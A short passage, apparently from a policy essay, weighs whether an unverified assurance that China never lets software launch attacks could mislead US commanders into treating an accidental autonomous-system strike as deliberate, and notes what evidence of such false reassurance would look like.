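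False confidence would be more dangerous inside a government. Suppose American commanders believe an unverified promise that China never lets software start an attack. If a malfunctioning Chinese system then fires on a US ship, they could be more likely to conclude that a Chinese leader ordered it, and to retaliate for an accident.

But military planners are unlikely to rely on a remark made on television, and a promise that received so little attention cannot have reassured many people. Evidence of false reassurance would include an official citing the understanding as a reason to reject new rules or stop work on the incident channel. Crisis plans that treated every Chinese attack as deliberate would also be evidence, but outsiders would probably never see them.
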